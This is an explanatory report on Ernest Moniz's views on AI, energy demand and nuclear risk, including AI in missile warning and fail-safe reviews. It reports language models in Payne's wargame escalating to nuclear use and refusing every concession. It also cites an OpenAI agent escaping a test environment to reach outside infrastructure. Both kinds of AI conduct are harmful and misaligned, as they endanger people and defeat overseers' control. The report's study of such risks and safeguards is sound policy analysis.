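# Ernest Moniz on AI's implications for nuclear and biological risk

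## Moniz's career and his views on AI's demand for electricity

Ernest Moniz is an American nuclear physicist who was US Secretary of Energy from 2013 to 2017. He then spent eight years as chief executive of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit. Former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001 to reduce nuclear, biological and emerging-technology threats. Moniz's work on artificial intelligence concerns decisions about using nuclear weapons, the misuse of biology, and the electricity that data centres consume.

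Moniz's views on AI carry weight because he ran the department that maintains America's nuclear warheads and negotiated over nuclear technology with a hostile government. He is not an AI researcher, and he left government before large language models existed.

### From MIT to the Iran agreement

Moniz earned his doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford in 1972. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the next year and stayed until 2013, according to the MIT Physics profile *Ernest J. Moniz*. He headed the physics department, directed an accelerator laboratory and founded the MIT Energy Initiative. He first worked in Washington under President Clinton, as associate director for science in the White House science office from 1995 to 1997 and then as under secretary of energy until 2001, according to a biography published for a hearing by the U.S. House of Representatives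 (2019). The Senate confirmed him as Secretary of Energy in May 2013 by a vote of 97 to 0.

His best-known work as Secretary was on the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. John Kerry, the Secretary of State, led the diplomacy, while Moniz negotiated the technical terms with Ali Akbar Salehi, an MIT graduate who headed Iran's atomic energy agency. These terms included how many centrifuges Iran could run and how much enriched uranium it could keep. The American side wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb if it broke the deal. Moniz had to judge which Iranian requests would still leave Iran at least a year away, and tell President Obama which concessions were safe.

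Three of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear warheads. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and since then the laboratories have relied on computer simulation to check that ageing warheads would still work. This is a large part of why the Department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, which are now also used for AI research. According to the Department's overview *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Department staff also adversarially test AI models for dangers that involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks on the power grid.

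Moniz's job as head of the Department of Energy taught him less about launch decisions than about warheads. He was in charge of the warheads, but the Pentagon operates the missiles, bombers and submarines and most of the network that would carry a launch order. He therefore speaks about launch decisions as a well-informed colleague of the people who were responsible for them.

### NTI and the change of leadership

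Moniz took over from Nunn at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in June 2017. In *NTI Board of Directors Announces 2025 Leadership Transition*, the organisation credited him and its president, Joan Rohlfing, with extending its mission to AI and other new technologies where they overlap with nuclear and biological security. Rohlfing left in June 2025, planning to start a company with her son that would use AI to reduce nuclear risk.

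Moniz is no longer chief executive of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), though many web pages still call him that. Christine Wormuth, Secretary of the Army from 2021 to 2025, took the post on 17 November 2025, according to NTI's *NTI Board Elects Christine E. Wormuth as President and CEO*, and Moniz stayed on as a co-chair of the board. NTI has since elected Ray Rothrock, a technology investor, to succeed Nunn as chair. It is unclear whether Moniz is still a co-chair.

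His main post today is at the EFI Foundation, an energy-policy institute he started in 2017 as the Energy Futures Initiative. The foundation's podcast episode *One Conversation Drives Energy Innovation with Ernest J. Moniz* (November 2026) introduces him as the institute's founder and chief executive.

These posts affect how closely a text on AI can be taken to reflect Moniz's own views. In an interview, he gives his own view. A statement he signed with Nunn, his long-standing partner on nuclear risk, or with a larger group uses wording that all the signatories could accept. Papers by NTI staff from 2017 to 2025 were published while he led the organization, but he may not have agreed with every sentence.

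### Three terms from nuclear decision-making

**Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3)** means the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of an attack, inform a leader and carry orders to nuclear forces. It runs from early-warning satellites and radars to submarine and missile crews. AI could be used at many points in between, so "AI in NC3" can mean anything from cleaning up radar data to recommending a strike.

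**Human in the loop** is the rule that a person, not a machine, makes the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. A president who gave the order would satisfy the rule even if software had detected the launch, judged whether the alarm was real and ranked the possible responses. Moniz's warning about AI-written briefings starts from the fact that the rule doesn't cover these earlier steps.

**Decision time** is the time a leader has between a warning of attack and the last moment for ordering a response. Moniz estimated it while he was at NTI, in *Former Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz*, an episode of Lynn Thoman's podcast 3 Takeaways. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Detecting and identifying it takes up much of that time, and the president "probably has about 10 minutes" to decide whether the data are correct and what to do. A missile from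 a submarine near the American coast would leave less time.

### How much electricity data centres will need

Moniz tends to discuss nuclear weapons and nuclear power together. In an interview with the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, he first raised his concern about AI in nuclear launch decisions and then discussed nuclear energy as a power source for data centres, according to the EFI Foundation's short summary, *Moniz speaks with The National on AI's Potential Use in Nuclear Weapons*.

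He told Thoman that American electricity demand had been almost flat for the better part of 20 years, and that the government's Energy Information Administration now expected it to grow by about 3 per cent a year. That rate compounds to 16 per cent over five years, in an industry used to planning for almost no growth. Moniz said data centres accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the growth that various utilities were seeing, and would probably take about 9 per cent of all US electricity by 2030. He added that data centres also run ordinary commerce and finance, and that electric vehicles and other new uses will add to demand later.

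Moniz's central guess of 9 per cent is the upper limit in the Department of Energy's overview, which projects "up to 9%" by 2030. An earlier official forecast had a higher upper limit. In *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024), the department expected data-centre use to double or triple by 2028. The report behind that announcement, by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, put the share at 4.4 per cent in 2023 and between 6.7 and 12 per cent in 2028.

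Newer estimates have risen again. *The Cloud Has to Be Built Somewhere*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, cites a range of 9 to 17 per cent by 2030 from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. Moniz's figure is at the bottom of that range, so if he was wrong, his figure was probably too low. All such forecasts are shaky, though, because developers often ask several utilities to supply one project, and a forecaster can easily count it more than once.

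Yearly shares also don't show demand in the single busiest hour, which is what grid operators worry about most. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration says wind and solar can't support AI* reports that a Department of Energy grid study projects a rise in peak demand of at least 100 gigawatts by 2030, with 50 of them due to data centres. (A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt.) Half is well below Moniz's 80 to 90 per cent, but both figures can be right, because he was describing particular utilities and data centres cluster in a few places.

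### Gas now, reactors later

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that electricity limits the growth of American computing more than anything else, and that the deciding factor is "speed-to-power", or how soon a new site can get its supply. In Northern Virginia the wait can be up to seven years.

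Moniz expects utilities to rely in the near term on plants that can run on demand. At CERAWeek 2024, an energy-industry conference in Houston, he reportedly said that utilities would "have to lean more heavily on natural gas, coal and nuclear plants" and perhaps back new gas plants to meet spikes in demand. The wording is second-hand, from a Forbes article by Jay Bhatty as relayed in EFI Foundation's *Moniz in Forbes on the Future of Natural Gas*.

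His reasoning is better documented, because he explained it at length to Thoman. He and his colleagues had gone through the data on Texas wind power for all of 2019, hour by hour. On 90 days there was essentially no wind, nine of them in a row. Gas plants filled the gap. Batteries, he said, can cover a couple of hours, but not a nine-day lull. A wind farm's low running cost therefore leaves out the cost of backup. High-voltage lines between regions would help, since the wind may be blowing in Oklahoma or Nebraska when Texas is calm, but Moniz said he had "scars to show" from trying to get such lines built across state borders.

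David Turk (2025), deputy secretary of energy under President Biden, had different priorities. He told a House committee that solar, wind and storage are the quickest way to power new AI data centres in the near term. He said the country has plenty of gas, but manufacturers cannot supply gas turbines fast enough, and geothermal and nuclear power will come later. Developers' plans fit his account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, from filings compiled by the data company Cleanview, that renewables make up nearly 80 per cent of planned generating capacity and that there are far fewer applications for gas and nuclear plants.

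Part of this disagreement arises because Turk and Moniz are addressing different questions. Turk is concerned with what a developer can connect soonest, and Moniz with what keeps the servers running in a windless week. A region could add solar and wind quickly and keep its old gas plants for days when they produce too little. The two still disagree about whether to build many new gas plants, and the turbine shortage counts against Moniz's 2024 position on that, at least for this decade. The need for backup also depends on how far data centres can cut their own use when the grid is short of power. Turk wants them to do much more of this, and if operators can do it cheaply, less backup will be needed.

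Over the longer run, Moniz wants low-carbon sources that do not depend on the weather. The EFI Foundation's *Moniz highlights nuclear energy and hydrogen in the clean energy transition* presents nuclear energy as the only firm source that emits no greenhouse gases. This is too strong, because hydropower and modern geothermal energy, which Moniz named to Thoman as low-carbon options, can also run steadily. He was hopeful but cautious about fusion. He thought the world would know within the decade whether it can produce commercial electricity, but he did not promise that it would become widespread in that time. He also does not expect electricity to displace other fuels quickly. The EFI Foundation's *Moniz Discusses Iran and Decarbonization on S&P Global's Energy Evolution Podcast* quotes him as saying in 2026 that "we don't expect the economy to be fully electrified anytime soon".

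### The dispute over gas-industry money

Critics have linked Moniz's support for natural gas to industry funding. In May 2024 Phil McKenna reported in Inside Climate News that academics and members of Congress had attacked a report from Moniz's institute that promoted natural gas and its export in liquefied form, and that the industry had helped fund. Moniz also oversaw a 2011 MIT study that recommended gas as a cleaner fuel, and Paul Thacker pointed out in the medical journal BMJ in 2022 that a nonprofit created by the gas industry had funded it. Some environmental groups opposed Moniz's nomination in 2013, citing his support for fracking and his past ties to companies such as BP. In 2020 Greenpeace USA urged Joe Biden not to give him a cabinet post.

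The foundation's answer is a general one. Its reports carry a statement that it keeps its editorial independence from public and private sponsors.

Neither that assurance nor the funding alone can settle the matter. The substantive dispute is about methane. Moniz told Thoman that the largest single cut in US emissions came from burning gas instead of coal. That is fair for emissions at the power station, where gas releases much less carbon dioxide. But natural gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it remains in the atmosphere, and wells and pipelines leak it. With enough leakage, gas loses its advantage over coal. For a reader who distrusts the sponsors, the institute's claims about leaks and new gas plants therefore deserve the most scrutiny. The demand forecast is much less open to this criticism, because the government and the utilities' researchers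 arrived at similar or higher numbers.

### Building reactors in series

Moniz told Thoman that the country was having "a bit of a nuclear renaissance", then added that people had heard this many times before. Cost is one reason for the earlier disappointments. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the country's newest large reactors, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget.

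The Nuclear Scaling Initiative is a response to that record. The EFI Foundation runs it with NTI and the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. Its case is that the United States has kept building first copies. The first reactor of a design bears the cost of finishing the drawings, winning the licence, setting up suppliers and training crews, and later copies can reuse most of this. Economists describe the effect with a learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls each time the number built doubles. If the first unit costs C and the learning rate is L, unit number n costs

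C × n^(log₂(1 − L)).

At an illustrative rate of 10 per cent, the second reactor would cost 90 per cent as much as the first, the fourth 81 per cent and the eighth 73 per cent.

Utilities would all rather buy the eighth reactor of a design than the first. The initiative therefore proposes an order book, in which several buyers commit to one design together and share the early risk. Large technology companies are plausible buyers, since they need steady power and have money. The savings from repeated construction disappear if buyers ask for changes or crews disperse between projects, because each plant is then effectively the first of its kind. NTI is involved because more reactors mean more nuclear material to guard.

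Data centres can get nuclear power soonest from old plants, but those plants add little capacity. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the three restarts together at 2.25 gigawatts, less than a twentieth of the 50 gigawatts that data centres may add to peak demand by 2030. Reactors built in series would help only in the 2030s and after.

### The Department of Energy's own use of AI

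The Department of Energy, which Moniz once led, now has a large AI programme called the Genesis Mission, launched by President Trump in November 2025. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single system to speed up research. Its stated aims include energy and national security. The Department is also offering companies federal land for data centres and the power plants to supply them.

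Moniz's institute, the EFI Foundation, has criticised the reach of the Genesis Mission. The text accompanying its December podcast episode, *AI for DOE, DOE for AI with Adria Wilson* (2026), says that the programme aims to accelerate discovery "but largely stops there", when the Department also needs help moving inventions from the laboratory to the market. That is the foundation's wording, not Moniz's. The episode's proposals come from its guest, Adria Wilson of the Clean Economy Project. She describes a reactor bracket that AI designed with regulatory limits in mind, suggests that AI could help officials review funding applications with a person in the loop, and says the Department must clean up its data first.

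Moniz's own example of AI in public service is NTI's trial of machine learning to detect nuclear proliferation. He told Thoman that machine learning is good at finding very small signals in enormous amounts of data. In one country, which he did not name, the trial found five or six previously unidentified entities, along with suspicious patterns of trade.

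## How AI could mislead a leader deciding on nuclear use

Moniz praised machine learning for finding faint signals in enormous amounts of trade data. Armed forces want to use it in missile warning for the same reason, but that use worries him much more. He explained why in a February 2025 interview with The National at the Munich Security Conference.

Moniz notes that a leader who is told missiles are on the way has only minutes to decide whether to believe it, and that leaders have received false data before. He expects AI to prepare the leader's briefing, though nobody fully understands how these systems reach their conclusions. So even if a human makes the final decision, they may base it on an account of events that no human has checked.

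In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin make a similar case about current systems. They warn that AI could amplify leaders' mental blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation. None of this requires a future superintelligence or a computer that launches the missiles itself.

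Moniz returned to the subject in November 2025, when he spoke with Christiane Amanpour on the Ex-Files podcast about nuclear testing, AI and a regional nuclear-energy consortium, according to an NTI newsletter (2025). ExchangeMonitor's account, *Former EnergySec and NTI head says “ambiguity” in nuclear testing* (2025), is about testing and quotes him as saying that a return to explosive tests would have a "quite terrible" impact. He also discussed what AI and the war in Iran mean for nuclear security at CERAWeek 2026, according to EFI Foundation's *Moniz on DSR Network's AI, Energy, and Climate Podcast*. These summaries don't give his reasoning on AI, so the Munich interview is still the better guide to it.

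### A missile warning, minute by minute

Hruby and Miller (2021) explain in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the American warning system uses satellites to detect the infrared heat of a launch and ground radars to then track the missile. The two work on different physical principles, so something that fools an infrared camera will probably not fool a radar as well. A satellite detection triggers an alert at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado. Analysts there check whether radar confirms it and where the missile is heading. They pass the warning to military and political leaders only if they believe it, and then they do so quickly.

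The table below shows how the time might divide up if Russia launched a missile at the United States. The 30-minute flight and the 10 minutes for the president to decide are Moniz's figures. The other times are only illustrative.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Where AI could enter | What a person could still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A satellite detects heat | Telling a rocket from other heat sources and noise | The raw satellite data |
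| 2–12 | NORAD analysts compare satellite and radar data | Merging data from many sensors, predicting the target | Whether each sensor station, asked directly, sees the same thing |
| 12–15 | Staff prepare and deliver the briefing | Writing the summary, ranking possible responses | Which analyst stands behind each claim |
| 15–25 | The president decides | Answering questions, forecasting the enemy's next move | Very little, beyond questioning the advisers on the call |
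| 25–30 | The order reaches the missile crews | Choosing the most reliable communication route | Whether the order is authentic |

Hruby and Miller put the decision time for such an attack at about 15 minutes, which would ease the schedule a little.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, could affect the decision well before the president joins the call. For example, the merged display at NORAD might show an attack with high confidence while one radar station detects nothing. An analyst who trusts the display will suspect that the radar is wrong. The officer who writes the briefing trusts the analyst, and the president trusts the officer. The briefing may not mention that the radar detected nothing, and although people are involved at every stage, possibly none of them will have checked the raw data.

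Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated. Hruby and Miller describe Pathfinder, an AI system that NORAD was developing with a Pentagon technology unit to merge military, commercial and government sensor data. They also report that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led US Northern Command, argued in 2020 that, for the sake of speed, missile detection should have a human "on the loop", someone who supervises the machine instead of approving its conclusions one by one.

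Russia arranges the human check differently. Its system sends an automated warning to the leadership. A duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is a mistake, but by then it is already on its way.

### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning computers, and screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without President Carter on board. NORAD staff contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none of them had detected a launch. The alarm was over in about six minutes.

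The staff could tell that the screens were wrong without finding the fault, because they could contact the sensor stations directly, bypassing the computer that produced the false picture. This check is easy to lose if software merges satellite, radar and intelligence data before anyone looks at them. Engineers can keep direct lines to each station, but the officer on duty also needs time to use them and has to be willing to believe a radar crew over the screen.

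AI might also have ended the 1979 alarm sooner. A program that constantly compared the main display with the live sensors could have flagged the mismatch at once. Hruby and Miller see a similar benefit in AI that spots patterns of error in a faulty warning system and helps operators find the cause.

### What NTI's researchers found

Hruby and Miller wrote their paper as staff, though they thank Moniz for encouraging them to evaluate both benefits and perils. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, became the Department of Energy's under secretary for nuclear security in 2021.

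The paper is more optimistic than Moniz about AI in briefings. It says AI decision-support tools carry relatively low risk and would probably make a crisis more stable. For example, such a tool might show that no massive attack was under way and that panic was spreading through social media. Its strongest warning is about automated retaliation, which it says states should avoid.

The difference is partly because Hruby and Miller were writing in 2021, before decision support meant language models that can produce a fluent presidential briefing in seconds. At the time, it meant software that sorted drone video, merged intelligence or simulated the next moves in a conflict. They still warned that users would need training to avoid automation bias, and that a wrong analysis could pass from conventional military systems into nuclear ones. They also suggested that decision-support tools should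 always offer non-nuclear responses alongside nuclear ones.

They are closer to Moniz's view on early warning. They say a human in the loop may struggle to notice the AI's errors or work out an independent answer in time. The underlying problem is a lack of data. Machine learning depends on examples and can fail badly in situations unlike those it was trained on. Missile tests provide some examples of launches, but there are few examples of warning systems failing and none of a large nuclear attack. Developers have to fill the gap with simulated data, which may leave out situations they didn't anticipate. An enemy could also corrupt the training data or send signals designed to fool the system.

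For NTI's second study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. The study, from the FutureSafe programme, is also staff work, and NTI published it on 25 November 2025, eight days after Moniz handed over as chief executive. It describes a human in the loop as possibly "necessary but insufficient", because AI can make the information reaching that human less reliable.

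One interviewee said, much as Moniz does, that a language model can instantly produce a detailed report whose polish a president may take as a sign that subordinates have already applied their own judgement. The president may never have faced, or even rehearsed, a decision to use nuclear weapons. Other interviewees worried about deliberate deception, such as a deepfake of a trusted adviser. An enemy might want the president to believe in a nonexistent attack or doubt a real one.

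Moniz and Hruby were both among the 32 people interviewed, and Shaw and colleagues do not say who made the point about polished briefings. The point may have come from Moniz himself, so it cannot be counted as independent support for his view. The study helps explain how the danger might arise, but interviews cannot establish how likely it is.

The interviewees also saw benefits. More sensors and faster merging of data could reduce false warnings, and AI could suggest ways out of a crisis that hadn't occurred to anyone. To limit AI errors in early warning, Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models vote. The arithmetic looks good if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of three models wrongly reports an attack in a fraction p of harmless events. The chance that at least two are wrong together is

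3p² − 2p³.

If three models each err in 1 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in only about 0.03 per cent of cases. But if all three always fail on the same events, voting leaves the error rate at 1 per cent. Models trained on similar simulated attacks could easily fail on the same events, so a radar that doesn't need such training is a better check than another model of the same kind.

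### Would a president defer to a machine?

A president seems unlikely to order a nuclear strike because a computer recommended it. Every past warning of a nuclear attack has been false, which is a good reason to doubt any warning that arrives in calm times. Leaders may also distrust the AI itself, since Hruby and Miller describe a "trust gap" in which people at first tend to reject AI recommendations, especially those that go against their experience.

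The same paper adds that, in some studies, people later came to trust automated results even over their own expert judgement. This trust would grow more among analysts than in a president, who might first use the system during a nuclear crisis. Analysts would use it on every shift, see it classify test flights and satellite launches correctly, and reasonably come to rely on it, even though their job is to catch its mistakes.

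A president who would never obey a computer might still accept its conclusion from a general reading a briefing aloud. A leader's distrust of AI therefore protects against knowingly handing the decision to a machine, but much less against the risk that concerns Moniz. Distrust can also be dangerous, because a suspicious leader might ignore an AI that correctly reported a false alarm. And leaders are least likely to doubt a warning in a crisis, when an attack seems plausible.

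### Language models in the leader's chair

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the best-known recent experiment on language models and nuclear crises, had models play the leaders themselves. It did not test models briefing a human leader.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three models released in 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) command rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and their actions could range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced one side's action with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told.

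Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Claude never reached it, Gemini did in 7 per cent of its games (one game) and GPT-5.2 in 14 per cent (two games). Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, though it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

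The study's figure of 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and threats and does not require anyone to use a weapon.

Two other results are more worrying for anyone who wants AI to rank a president's options. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A model advising a president during a missile warning would always have a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

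The games had no human players for comparison, and a contest that ends with a winner may itself encourage aggression. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected how the models behaved.

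None of this measures Moniz's greatest fear, that people will miss an error in the AI's output. A more direct test would give experienced officers ten minutes to act on a briefing that contains a planted mistake. Some would get a version written by AI and others a version written by colleagues, and the researchers would count how often each group caught the mistake.

### Could better warning give leaders more time?

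The strongest argument against Moniz's pessimism is that AI could relieve the time pressure on leaders, which is his starting point. Hruby and Miller think that using AI with today's satellites and radars would probably make nuclear crises more stable, if the risks are managed. Faster analysis would give leaders more time to decide, and fuller information would help them use that time well. Agahi also thinks AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists using AI to strengthen human oversight as one of its five principles.

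If software compares the satellite and radar data faster, leaders gain time and lose nothing. But Hruby and Miller also describe a case in which analysts have already seen launch preparations at a site. When a satellite then detects heat there, the system could alert leaders before a second sensor confirms the launch. Leaders would gain time because the president's deliberation would start before the kind of check that ended the 1979 alarm. They would adjust if the confirmation never came.

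Leaders also might not use the time AI saves to think. Hruby and Miller cite two military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want an AI system that detects an attack and directs the response itself, using decisions made in advance. They argue that attacks now unfold too fast. In a September 2026 NTI staff post, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams raises the opposite concern that AI could shorten the time for decisions, and people may then have to rely on it to keep up.

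AI that could find mobile missiles before launch would give Washington earlier notice of an attack. But China and North Korea depend on such missiles to survive a first strike, so they might respond by deciding to fire as soon as they received a warning. They would then have less time to check whether the warning was real, and a false alarm on their side would be just as dangerous to Americans as one in the United States.

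AI is most likely to reduce the risk of mistaken nuclear use when it adds a check to the existing ones, and to increase it when it merges or replaces them. Moniz is therefore right to worry about AI briefing a leader, since a fluent summary can hide the disagreement between sensors that the leader most needs to hear about. His argument is weaker against AI that works alongside analysts and alerts them when sensors disagree.

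James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has also proposed a way to gain time without AI, in which presidents "decide under attack". As Hruby and Miller describe it, while missiles seemed to be in flight, the president would say what should happen if nuclear explosions began and the president died. Nobody would carry out the order until several explosions had been confirmed and a number of hours had passed. A false alarm would then not lead to a launch, however convincing the briefing had been. The drawback is that a real attack could destroy American missiles in their silos before anyone fired them, and avoiding that loss is the main reason for the ten-minute deadline.

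## Fail-safe reviews and agreements to keep humans in control

Moniz and Nunn have put most of their effort into fail-safe reviews, in which a country searches its own nuclear weapons, warning systems and procedures for ways that someone could use a nuclear weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. They want every nuclear-armed state to hold one. A country can do this in peacetime without rewriting its nuclear strategy, whereas Winnefeld's plan would change what a president decides once missiles seem to be in flight.

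Nunn first proposed this to all nuclear-armed states in March 2020, according to *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a chronology from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts. He and Moniz argued for it together in Foreign Affairs in December 2020, in The Washington Post in November 2021 and again in Foreign Affairs in April 2023.

### Where AI fits in their diagnosis

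Well before they wrote about AI, Moniz and Nunn (2019) argued in *The Return of Doomsday* that the risk of a US-Russian confrontation involving nuclear weapons was higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Without mentioning AI, they blamed the collapse of arms control treaties, the hostility that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, the lack of contact between the two militaries, cyberattacks, and fast new missiles that leave a defender less time to respond.

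The article opens with an imagined crisis. Russia shoots down a NATO observer aircraft that has strayed over Kaliningrad, and NATO rushes forces to the region. Someone unknown then hacks Russia's early-warning system to show a false NATO air attack. Moscow has minutes to check the warning and no regular crisis talks with NATO to rely on. It fires conventional missiles, NATO strikes back, and Russia soon uses a low-yield nuclear weapon.

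This story could happen in much the same way with a faulty AI system in place of the hacker, so Moniz's later warning about AI is a new version of an old one. But most of the 2019 list has nothing to do with AI. Fixing the software would not restore New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

The 2023 article appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In its summary, NTI stresses the erosion of arms control and the two men's concession that the war may make disarmament unachievable for now. The summary doesn't mention AI. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet on the American review, also gives cyber threats as the reason for holding one.

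AI had become more prominent by February 2026, when the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), APLN, the European Leadership Network, China's Grandview Institution and NTI published *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*. Its list of dangers puts AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making ahead of cyberattack. Moniz and Nunn are among the conveners of the EASLG, a group of former officials and experts who issue joint proposals on nuclear risk. Many people had to accept the paper's wording, so it is weaker evidence of Moniz's own priorities than his Munich interview.

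### What a fail-safe review does

The model for fail-safe reviews is an American review from 1990 to 1992. Nunn, then chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, pushed for it, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered an advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Most of the committee's findings are still secret, but NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the public ones.

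The committee had to consider how to prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a valid order while ensuring that the weapons work promptly when a valid order arrives. These requirements can conflict. An extra lock, for example, helps prevent unauthorized use but may keep a weapon from working promptly. Five study groups examined policy, the weapons, the command network, coded control devices, and devices that could destroy a missile after launch. The committee also took briefings from experts outside government, had "red teams" challenge its findings, and considered dissenting views.

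In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024), Steve Andreasen, a consultant to NTI and former White House official, gives examples of the resulting changes that range from a promise never to use nuclear weapons first to a warhead design that a terrorist could not set off. The usual examples are more modest. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists coded locks, switches that physically prevent detonation, and the two-person rule, under which nobody can launch or detonate a weapon alone.

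These measures differ in how much they would help with the danger Moniz associates with AI, which is that a president could believe a false warning and give a valid order.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Would it stop a valid order that rests on a false warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | A thief or rogue crew using a weapon | No, because an authorised crew can unlock it |
| Arm/safe switch | A detonation when other safety steps fail | No |
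| Two-person rule | One officer acting alone | No, because both officers would see a valid order |
| Device to destroy a missile in flight | A mistaken launch | Yes, if someone finds the error before the missile lands |
| Duty to consult before giving the order | A hasty decision | Perhaps, if there is time |
| Direct calls to radar and satellite stations | A false warning reaching the president | Yes, if staff have time and believe the stations |

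The best-known safeguards stop people who lack the authority to use nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a president who had been misled. For the risks from AI, the most useful part of a review is therefore its examination of the warning system and the people who run it.

In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), policy fellow Nikita Gryazin proposes that fail-safe reviews examine whether anyone could corrupt an AI system's data or outputs, whether it is clear who is responsible for each step, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. He also wants barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their role. He cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure, though he grants that this doesn't show a language model could break into nuclear command systems.

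Reviewers could go further and put a false attack on the screens during an exercise. Unlike a written inspection of the software, this would show how many officers called the sensor stations directly, as NORAD staff did in 1979, and how many trusted the display.

### What the two American reviews changed

The 1992 review led to at least one important change. The Navy's ballistic-missile submarines had no coded control devices of the kind the committee studied, and NTI's researchers found good evidence that the Pentagon added them by 1996 or 1997. There is also some public evidence that officials clarified the procedures for emergency action messages, the coded orders sent to nuclear crews. Andreasen credits the committee with more than 50 steps in all. There is little public information about what the committee recommended, or what the Pentagon did, on devices to destroy missiles in flight,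 which would matter most after a false alarm.

Congress ordered a second review in December 2021, in the defence act for the 2022 fiscal year. Moniz and Nunn had published their Washington Post article a month earlier, but NTI had been working on the idea for well over a year and says it worked with Congress on the mandate. The act required the Secretary of Defense to arrange an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of American nuclear systems, similar to the 1992 one. The Biden administration took up the task in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 and included the systems that detect and assess an attack, which put AI in missile warning within the fail-safe review's scope.

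The reviewers finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing. Their conclusions about AI are not publicly known, and the review does not appear to have a public version. The fail-safe advisory committee's "final report" available online is the redacted report from 1992, which readers can easily mistake for the 2024 review.

It is also unclear how many of the new review's findings the government has implemented. Participants at an October 2025 meeting in Beijing recorded that NTI would keep encouraging Washington to implement them, so the work was evidently unfinished. NTI describes both American reviews as "successful". The submarines provide some evidence of this for the first review, but outsiders have only NTI's word for the second.

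### The president's sole authority

Moniz and Nunn also want to change the procedure for the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. In *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, Moniz and Nunn (2019) traced this arrangement to the Cold War, when planners put speed first because they feared a sudden Soviet attack.

In 2021 Moniz and Sam Nunn asked President Biden to issue new guidance that any order to use a nuclear weapon should involve consultation with specified officials in the executive branch and Congress "when the decision-making time allows" (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on Nuclear Use Authority*). They thought Congress could reinforce the rule in law, and that the guidance could avoid challenging the constitutional powers of either branch.

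The statement does not mention AI, and its exception covers the case that worries Moniz most. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning could skip the consultation. The rule would be more useful in a slower crisis, for example if the president was considering a first strike because intelligence suggested that an enemy was preparing to attack. Even then, the officials would need independent information, because consulting them would add little if they had all read the same AI-written briefing.

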